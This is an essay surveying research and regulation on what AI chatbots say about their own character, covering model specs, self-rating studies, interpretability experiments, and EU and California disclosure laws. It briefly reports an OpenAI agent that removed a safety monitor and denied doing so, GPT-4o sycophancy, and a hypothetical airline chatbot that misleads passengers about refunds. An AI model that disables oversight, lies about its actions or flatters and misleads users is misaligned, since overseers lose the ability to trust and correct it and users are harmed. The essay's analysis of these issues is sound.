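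Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions of the spec line by line. GPT should now flag any evidence that it is misaligned, meaning that its aims or behaviour depart from what its developers intended. It should also treat the side effects of its actions as real even when a task looks like a test. If OpenAI can train models to do this, the models' test results should better predict how they behave with customers.

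The new version also limits what a model should do out of good will. GPT may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of what she will eventually want as a decision she has already made. A model that told users "I want what's best for you" could therefore suggest that it will do more on their behalf than OpenAI intends.

OpenAI removed whole sections on loving humanity and being curious, and described the cuts as retiring style guidance. Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity is not a matter of style. But the cuts do make it harder for a model to justify claiming that it loves humanity, because it can no longer cite an instruction to love humanity as evidence.

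The Spec describes what OpenAI is aiming for. The company admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" it, and in the week before the revision it disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so, Constantin reports. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of models against their own developers' published specifications, describes an earlier lapse, an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o more sycophantic (inclined to flatter and agree with users), contrary to OpenAI's specification. A model that answered "Are you good?" by reciting the five values would be telling the passenger what OpenAI hopes it will be like.

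Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's document, which consists of principles and rules of action, with Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, which emphasises character and virtue. Prama, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models*, found a similar contrast. Two annotators matched phrases in each developer's documents to pairs of opposite traits, such as cruel and kind, and counted how often each pair came up.

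| Developer's documents | Most frequent traits (number of mentions) |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, on Claude | Kind (5), real as opposed to fake (4), transparent (4) |
| OpenAI | Obedient (5), follower (5), careful (4) |

Small counts like these depend heavily on how the annotators read each phrase. For example, they took "designed to play one participant, called the assistant" as a sign that OpenAI wants its model to be a follower. In the 2025 Spec, that phrase only means that the model writes one side of a conversation.

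Anthropic's documents seem to give Claude more freedom to talk about its values. But Prama and colleagues quote phrases from them that include "non-deceptive", "no hidden agendas" and "avoid false impressions". The last is a demanding standard, because a literally true answer can still give a false impression. If Claude calls itself caring, it has to consider what the listener will take that to mean.

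OpenAI has also changed what it wants its models to say about consciousness. In a forum post, Diacoumis welcomed an earlier change to the Spec that encouraged the model to express uncertainty about whether it is conscious. Previously, the model was supposed to deny it. Diacoumis argues that it is not obvious whether an AI is conscious. If that is right, a chatbot shouldn't flatly deny having a character because it supposedly has no inner life.

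### How models rate themselves

Prama and colleagues asked 22 language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, to rate their own personalities on 464 pairs of opposite traits. The scale ran from 0 (entirely the first trait) to 100 (entirely the second). The researchers sent each pair in a separate request, so a model couldn't adjust later answers to fit earlier ones.

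They then compared the results with the public's ratings of 2,000 fictional characters on the same traits. Earlier work had reduced those ratings to six dimensions, including fool to hero, angel to demon and traditionalist to adventurer. The researchers could then place each model among the characters and see which ones it most resembled.

The closed-source models, whose developers don't release them for download, described themselves as some combination of hero, angel, traditionalist and geek. The fictional characters they most closely matched included Data from *Star Trek*, Vision from *WandaVision* and Janet from *The Good Place*. Open-source models described themselves less consistently, and their matches included Cypher, who betrays his friends in *The Matrix*.

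Prama and colleagues report a gap between how models describe themselves and how they behave. Models claim to be precise, but they hallucinate, presenting invented information as fact. Sycophancy complicates their claim to be kind, and their failures when acting as agents contradict their claim to be obedient. The researchers conclude that self-ratings come from the same training that shapes a model's behaviour and should not be read as neutral measurements of its character.

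The closed-source models gave consistent answers, but that is only weak evidence that the answers are true. Many heroes in stories are also loyal and wise, so a model that has learned from those stories can describe a convincing hero without behaving like one. Data, Vision and Janet are all artificial beings who help people, so the models may have been describing a good AI from fiction.

The task was also odd. Models had to rate how they behave in typical conversations, but this is hard to do because a model can't look back over its other conversations when it gets a new request.

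Still, one kind of failure doesn't prove that a model lacks the corresponding trait, since a generally precise model can sometimes hallucinate. The passenger needs to know whether models that rate themselves as more honest deceive people less. If they do, self-ratings could help her choose between two chatbots even if every model rates itself too highly.

### Training a model to deny having a mind

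Training can make an AI deny having a character as easily as it can make it boast of one, so calling itself a tool isn't necessarily the safer choice, even though the description isn't flattering. Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, studied this in three small models: Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. All three had been through safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests.

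Earlier research had found that a single direction in a model's internal activity largely controls whether it refuses requests. Kim and colleagues removed that direction to simulate how models would behave without safety training, then asked the models how much of a mind various things have, including themselves. In a follow-up, *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (Kim, Street and colleagues, 2026), they also found a direction linked to claims of being conscious and strengthened it.

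| Average mind attributed to (0–10) | Safety-trained model | Refusal direction removed | Consciousness direction strengthened | Human respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 2.17 | 4.77 | 7.04 | – |
| Chatbots | 2.41 | 4.39 | 6.95 | 2.57 |
| Non-human animals | 4.04 | 5.59 | 7.54 | 6.25 |
| Humans | 7.00 | 7.57 | 7.11 | – |

The same model can thus rate itself as having almost no mind or a great deal of one, depending on an adjustment to its internal activity, so neither rating is good evidence of whether it has a mind. Removing the refusal direction barely changed the model's rating of humans, which counts against the explanation that the removal just made it agree to more things in general.

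Safety training doesn't seem to make models worse at understanding people. Removing the refusal direction had no clear effect on tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want. A developer could therefore train a chatbot not to claim feelings without making it socially inept. As a side effect, though, the safety-trained models also attributed much less of a mind to animals than people do. Kim and colleagues worry that this, together with the models' lower belief in God, will limit how well they can discuss religion or animal minds.

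In all three conditions, the models' ratings of themselves were statistically indistinguishable from their ratings of chatbots in general. Kim and colleagues think this points to some degree of self-reference. A simpler possibility is that the models applied a general assessment of chatbots to themselves. If so, someone who asks a chatbot about its inner life may be getting an answer about chatbots in general.

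These experiments concern claims to have a mind, and none of the models rated how morally good it was. The models were also much smaller than those most people now talk to.

### Overstating other people's virtue

A model can also express more confidence in someone's good motives than its internal activity supports. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, tested this with a story about Dr Bauer, a physician who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for services he never provided. Bauer either keeps quiet or reports it. The model Gemma 4 12B played hundreds of respondents and rated Bauer's motives on a six-point scale.

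When Bauer reported the fraud, Gemma rated his concern for others 0.87 to 1.16 points higher than human participants did, and his desire to harm the colleague lower. Four recent Claude models showed a similar pattern. When Bauer kept quiet, Gemma rated him lower than people did on every motive, good and bad, so its ratings were not more generous in every case.

Wu and Shi then compared the model's reports with its internal activity. They trained a probe, a simple formula that estimates from this activity how strongly the model registers a given motive. They put the probe's reading and the model's rating on the same scale, where 1 is the level for texts that state the motive outright and 0 is the level for texts that state an opposite motive.

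| Bauer's motive when he reports the fraud inside the clinic | Internal reading | The model's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 |
| Intent to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 |

The rating clearly exceeded the internal reading for duty and concern. The differences for the two bad motives were small enough to be due to chance, so there is no sign that the model internally attributed bad motives to Bauer more strongly than its ratings showed. A probe can miss a motive that the model represents in some other way, but the reading for duty did rise, to between 0.84 and 0.92, when the story stated that Bauer had acted from professional duty.

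The model could also recognise malice when the story gave a reason for it. In a second story, about an insurance employee, a hostile motive appeared in 8.5% to 16.3% of people's explanations and at most 1% of the model's. When the researchers added a sentence that gave the employee a grudge, the model's figure rose to between 55% and 93%.

The study covers other people's motives, and a model might treat its own differently. But if the habit extends to how a model describes itself, "I care about you" could overstate any concern for the user that the model detects in itself. Researchers could test this by applying the same method to a model's explanation of why it gave some advice.

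### Three sample answers

The airlines Heron and Plover, from the earlier example, have equally polite refund chatbots, but Heron's misleads 10 passengers in every 1,000 and Plover's misleads 100. Suppose a passenger asks Plover's chatbot whether it is good. It might answer:

> I'm a software tool that Plover uses to handle refunds. I have no character, good or bad.

The first sentence is true, and the second takes a side in an unsettled argument, though many philosophers would agree with it. The passenger may infer that a thing with no character has no bias either, but Plover wrote the chatbot's instructions and saves money if she accepts a voucher. The answer probably won't make her think the chatbot is fond of her, but it gives her no reason to check what it tells her about her refund. Heron's chatbot could truthfully say the same about itself, so the answer can't help her tell the two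 apart.

The chatbot could claim good values instead:

> Yes. I care about honesty, and I want you to get every pound you're owed.

The claim is doubtful even if values are only dispositions, because a chatbot that misleads one passenger in ten doesn't have a very reliable disposition to be honest. A developer might defend the claim as shorthand for how it trained the chatbot, but the passenger will probably infer that the chatbot is on her side against the airline.

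That belief could cost a passenger money. In Samson and Zaleskiewicz's trust game, people risked far more on an AI that supposedly wanted what was best for them than on a selfish one. A passenger may be more sceptical of a chatbot that vouches for itself, but if she believes even part of what Plover's chatbot says, she will trust it more when she should be more cautious.

A report of the chatbot's record might go like this:

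> People disagree about whether software can be good. Plover trained me to give accurate refund information, but in its last test I misled passengers in 100 of 1,000 conversations, mostly by not mentioning cash refunds. Plover saves money when you take a voucher, so I suggest checking the rules on Plover's website before you accept one.

This is true as long as the figures are accurate and up to date. From it, the passenger can learn who benefits from a bad answer and work out that checking is worth her time. With Heron's chatbot, which would report 10 conversations in 1,000, she could reasonably skip the check.

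The answer has weaknesses. A chatbot that misleads people about refunds might also mislead them about its record, so Plover should give it a fixed text to quote and publish the test where passengers can find it. The chatbot's frankness may also lead some passengers to trust it more than the figures justify. The answer is also long for a three-word question, especially if the passenger only wanted to know whether the chatbot works.

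A shorter version could keep most of the benefit: "Plover trained me to be honest, but I mislead about one passenger in ten, so please check what I tell you." The chatbot could give the details if she asks. It could even add that it values honesty, since she would already know how far to trust that claim.

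## What developers and laws should disclose

Plover could have its chatbot tell passengers that it misleads one in ten of them, but the airline saves money if they don't find out. A law could require Plover to tell them. It could also require Plover to disclose that the chatbot is an AI, or to describe accurately what kind of thing it is, such as whether it has feelings. A passenger deciding whether to accept a voucher most needs to know how the chatbot behaves, but most chatbot rules only ensure that she knows it is an AI.

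### What the EU and California require

The main examples are Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act and two California laws on companion chatbots. California defines these chatbots as AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations.

| | EU AI Act, Article 50 | California's SB 243 | California's Adam's Law (for children) |
|---|---|---|---|
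| Applies from | 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | Mostly 1 July 2027 |
| That it is an AI | Must be clear, unless obvious | Notice if a reasonable person would be misled | Notice, with periodic reminders |
| What kind of thing it is | Nothing | Nothing | No claims to be conscious or capable of emotion |
| How it behaves | Nothing on honesty | Yearly count of crisis referrals, from July 2027 | Outline of safety measures |

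*Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, explains that the EU's duty to identify chatbots applies whatever the system's level of risk. Article 50 of the EU AI Act also covers deepfakes and other synthetic content, and systems that recognise emotions or categorise people by their biometric data. A company could comply with Article 50 and still run a chatbot that misleads customers about refunds.

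*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, shortly before Article 50 took effect, and delayed most of the rules for high-risk AI until December 2027 or later. Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin to Me* describes the transparency duties as largely untouched. The exception is a duty to mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. According to Faegre Drinker (2026), systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

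The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) is narrower. It exempts bots that companies use only for customer service, so it would not require Plover's chatbot to identify itself, even to a passenger who took it for an employee. Operators of companion chatbots must tell any user they know to be a minor that the chatbot is an AI, and repeat this at least every three hours with a reminder to take a break.

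California is replacing those rules for minors. On 10 September 2026, its governor signed Adam's Law, named after a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. OpenAI supported it, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its duties start on 1 July (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). Its text deletes the old rules for minors and gives no later date for the deletion (GovBuddy, 2026, *SB 1119*). From January through June 2027, a chatbot that no reasonable person would mistake for a human may therefore not have to tell a child that it is an AI.

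Adam's Law is unusual in restricting what a chatbot can claim to be. Operators that let children use a chatbot must take reasonable measures to stop it from telling a child that it is "sentient, conscious, capable of emotion, or human". They must also try to prevent excessive flattery, simulated romantic interest and claims to understand the child through a special relationship.

The public will learn less about how these chatbots behave. Under SB 243, operators must report how often they refer users to crisis services, and the state will publish the data. But a high number could mean that a chatbot is good at noticing distress or that many distressed people use it. Adam's Law requires independent audits, but the attorney general can request a report only for cause and must keep it confidential. Parents will get a high-level description of the safeguards.

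California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, goes further by requiring the largest developers to publish a report with each new frontier model and notify the state of critical safety incidents. But it mainly addresses catastrophic harm, which does not include the harm from a chatbot that hides cash refunds.

### What an AI label changes

Labelling a message as AI-written makes people feel less cared for, even when the words are the same. In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024), people described a difficult situation and received a reply. The researchers independently varied who wrote the reply and who the recipient was told had written it. AI-written replies made people feel more heard than human-written ones, but people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from an AI.

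*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin et al., 2025) found the same effect of labels in nine studies with 6,282 participants. An AI wrote all the replies, but participants rated them as more empathic and supportive when they were labelled as human-written. The difference came mainly from replies that emphasised caring about participants and sharing their feelings. Participants also rated replies labelled as human lower if they suspected the writer had used AI.

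A person who has lost her job may value a kind message partly because somebody took the time to write it. If she learns from a label that nobody did, she has a reason to value it less, so this reaction isn't simply prejudice. That reason doesn't apply to a refund deadline, which is equally useful whoever supplies it. These studies measured how empathic a reply seemed, so they show that people discount an AI's expressions of care, but not that people think the AI is dishonest.

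Disclosure can also reduce trust in people who use AI. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people (from professors to financial analysts) and organisations were trusted less if they disclosed their use of AI than if they didn't. The penalty remained when disclosure was compulsory, so requiring disclosure by law would not remove it. However, trust fell even further when someone else exposed the use of AI. An airline that secretly uses AI to write its apologies therefore risks losing more trust than it would by disclosing this itself.

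None of this helps a passenger compare two chatbots, since Heron's and Plover's would carry the same label.

### Machine, tool or companion

Another option is to tell people what kind of thing they are talking to. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 470 US adults who had no special knowledge of AI. Participants watched either no video or a video of under five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. The machine video explained how models generate text, the tool video covered what they are good for, and the companion video described them as potential social partners with intentions of their own. All participants then rated the extent to which language models have each of 40 mental capacities.

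| Average rating (1–7) | Companion video | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 capacities | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| Cognitive, such as reasoning and remembering | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional, a group that included having intentions | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological, such as feeling tired | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised the ratings even after the researchers excluded the five capacities it mentioned, so participants inferred more than they had been told. But the average was still low, at 2.15. Most people apparently continued to doubt that a language model has much of an inner life, even after a video that encouraged them to see it as a companion.

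The machine and tool videos did not lower the ratings compared with no video. People may have learned nothing new from them because they already saw language models as machines or tools. Low starting ratings can't be the whole explanation, because ratings for reasoning and memory had plenty of room to fall, even though ratings for emotion had little. Whatever the reason, the result gives little support to a law requiring every chatbot to describe itself as a tool so that people will see less mind in it.

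Such a law might affect trust instead. Participants who watched the tool video trusted language models' answers more than those who watched the companion video (4.77 compared with 4.31). The other two groups fell in between, so it is unclear how much the tool video raised trust and how much the companion video lowered it. The difference between the tool and companion groups is consistent with the finding that people who saw more feeling in ChatGPT were less inclined to take its advice.

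In a second experiment, with 604 people in August 2025, the companion video had the same effect on perceived mind. Participants also answered factual questions with help from an invented AI called Theta, some of whose answers contradicted themselves. For example, Theta might say that people can dive at a sunken city and then say that diving there is banned. Participants who had seen the machine video were less likely to rely on such answers. Explaining how a model produces text may therefore help people notice its mistakes, even if it doesn't change how much mind they see in it.

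### When only the wording changes

Many critics worry about subtler influences, such as news articles in which an AI "thinks" or "decides". Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether such words change how people see AI. Of the 815 participants, 718 read a packet of seven or eight pages about either language models or the recommendation systems that suggest films and products. Half of the packets used human-like language and half avoided it. For instance, one version said that nobody fully understands how models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

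Participants gave their views before and after reading. The researchers compared the changes on 13 measures, including who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans might lose control of it, and whether it is good for society.

A statistically non-significant result may only mean that the study was too small to find an effect. Hou and colleagues therefore used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A Bayes factor of 5 in favour of no effect means the data are five times as likely if the wording makes no difference as if it does. With both technologies combined, 12 of the 13 measures favoured no effect and the other was inconclusive.

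That is fairly strong evidence that reading human-like language once has little effect on these opinions. The evidence is weaker for language models alone, where seven measures favoured no effect, five were inconclusive, and one, on whether AI would match human teachers, gave weak evidence of an effect. The inconclusive measures included how responsible participants held the AI itself and whether they expected humans to lose control, which are among the measures closest to a judgement of character.

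The other 97 participants read articles warning of catastrophe, which left them thinking AI was worse for society and less confident that testing could make it safe. Because one session changed these views, it is harder to attribute the null results to the session being too short. Still, years of reading about AIs that "want" and "decide" might have an effect that one session does not.

Hou and colleagues cite two earlier studies that also found no overall effect of such language. One compared calling a car's AI "trustworthy" with calling it "reliable", which is close to the difference between praising its character and praising its performance.

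These results are compatible with Chen and colleagues' experiment. The companion video in that experiment made claims about what language models are, whereas Hou and colleagues tried to keep the claims the same and change only the words. The two studies also measured different things, and a person can see more mind in a chatbot without changing her view of its effect on jobs. Together, the studies suggest that regulators should worry less about journalists who write that a model "hallucinates" than about companies that market a model as a friend.

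### Reports of how AI behaves

The best-known public records of how AI systems behave are system cards, which developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish when they release new models. A system card describes what a model can do, how it behaved in safety tests and which risks remain, and can run to more than 100 pages.

Developers have also begun to report misconduct outside these planned tests. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Most dated from May or June, which could mean that the agents behaved better afterwards or that later cases were not yet known.

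Readers can't tell from the number 19 how often the agents misbehave without knowing how many tasks the agents carried out and how thoroughly OpenAI looked for problems. A company that monitors its agents closely will find more misconduct than one that barely checks, so a long list can be a sign of careful monitoring.

A simple count of misleading conversations can badly distort a comparison between the two airlines. Suppose Heron reviews all 1,000 of its chatbot's conversations in a month and finds 10 misleading ones, while Plover reviews a random 50 and finds 5. Heron's count is twice as high, but its rate is 1%, while Plover's sample suggests a rate of about 10%.

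| | Heron | Plover |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations reviewed | 1,000 | 50 |
| Misleading conversations found | 10 | 5 |
| Share of reviewed conversations | 1% | 10% |

If the airlines publish only the number they found, Plover's chatbot looks twice as honest as Heron's. If they must also publish how many conversations they reviewed, passengers can calculate the rates and see that Plover's chatbot is ten times worse. Plover could still cheat by reviewing only easy conversations, so the rule would have to make it choose conversations at random or let an outside auditor choose them.

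Few passengers would read a system card before asking about a refund, and reading it might not help them. The card covers the underlying model, but Plover writes the instructions that tell the chatbot to steer people towards vouchers. A model could pass all its developer's honesty tests and still mislead Plover's customers, so the airline, not just the developer, needs to test and report on the finished chatbot.

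Long reports can still help people who never open them. Researchers and journalists can check a system card's claims, and an airline can use it to choose a model. Passengers need something shorter, like the hygiene rating that many diners look at in a restaurant window without reading the inspector's notes. An example would be "misled 100 of 1,000 customers in its last test", with a link to the details.

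### Whether candour hurts everyone

A company that admits its AI misbehaved might also damage the reputation of other companies' AI. Reading about one AI's sabotage made people expect more wrongdoing from AIs in general, and Hou and colleagues' participants lost confidence in safety testing after reading about catastrophic risks. But neither experiment involved a company reporting its own AI's misconduct and explaining its response, so it is unclear whether such a report would reassure readers or seem to confirm their fears.

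If candour does hurt everyone, a company that publishes its incidents shares the harm with its rivals, while a silent rival may look better by comparison. Each company then has a reason to publish less and, worse, to look less hard for misconduct. A legal duty to report would make it harder for companies to gain by staying silent. It would work best if it also set a minimum amount of monitoring, since companies can't report misconduct they haven't found.

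In Schilke and Reimann's experiments, trust fell more when others exposed the use of AI than when users disclosed it themselves. This gives companies one selfish reason to be candid, though admitting misconduct may affect trust differently.

A loss of trust is also not always bad, since passengers may believe Plover's chatbot too readily. It does harm when they stop believing Heron's chatbot as well. Publishing comparable rates would limit that harm, because readers could see which chatbots deserved suspicion.

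### Rules on claims about character

A company can suggest that its chatbot means well without publishing a test, by advertising a "caring companion" or designing the chatbot to say that it missed the user. The case for regulating such claims is that people risk more on an AI they believe is on their side, as in the trust game. Customers usually can't check these claims, and the company profits if they believe them.

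Telling her that she is talking to an AI may not be enough to offset this. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 300* (2026), an analysis of a Californian bill, cites research suggesting that users of companion chatbots often know they are not talking to a person but respond emotionally anyway. It also quotes Minnesota's attorney general, who complains that companies remind users that chatbots aren't real while designing them to seem human. If that is right, a notice every three hours does little to counter a design that makes the chatbot seem human the rest of the time.

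There are also good arguments against such rules. Many users value the comfort they get from companion chatbots, and a strict rule could take it away from adults who understand what they are using. It is also hard to separate claims about feelings from good manners. "I love you" is such a claim, but "That sounds really hard" may only be polite. The studies of wording give little reason to think that banning a few human-like verbs would change what people believe.

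Developers also can't fully control what a chatbot says. Three industry groups opposed SB 300 because it would have replaced a duty to take "reasonable measures" against sexually explicit content with a duty to prevent such content. They argued that a company could then be liable for a single failure, however careful it had been. The same objection would apply to an absolute ban on claims of good character. Adam's Law avoids this objection by requiring only reasonable measures.

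Adam's Law also leaves open whether AI could be conscious. It restricts chatbots' claims of consciousness in conversations with children but does not require them to deny it, so a chatbot could still tell a child that people disagree about the question. Some developers now want their models to express this kind of uncertainty.

However, the ban leaves out the claims that matter most to whether people should believe a chatbot. It covers "I have feelings" but not "I always tell the truth," even though a child who believes the claim about honesty has more reason to act on bad advice.

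A better rule would require evidence for such claims. A carmaker that advertises its fuel economy has to measure it, and an airline that advertises an honest chatbot could be required to publish how often the chatbot misleads people. Plover could then call its chatbot honest only alongside the figure of 100 in 1,000, so it would probably use a different word. Even "on your side" can be partly tested by counting how often the chatbot recommends a voucher to people who would be better off with cash.

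Plover might respond by dropping all such words and giving its chatbot a kind voice instead. That would be much harder to regulate, but Plover may also gain less from it, since a warm tone alone had little effect on how moral people thought a chatbot was.
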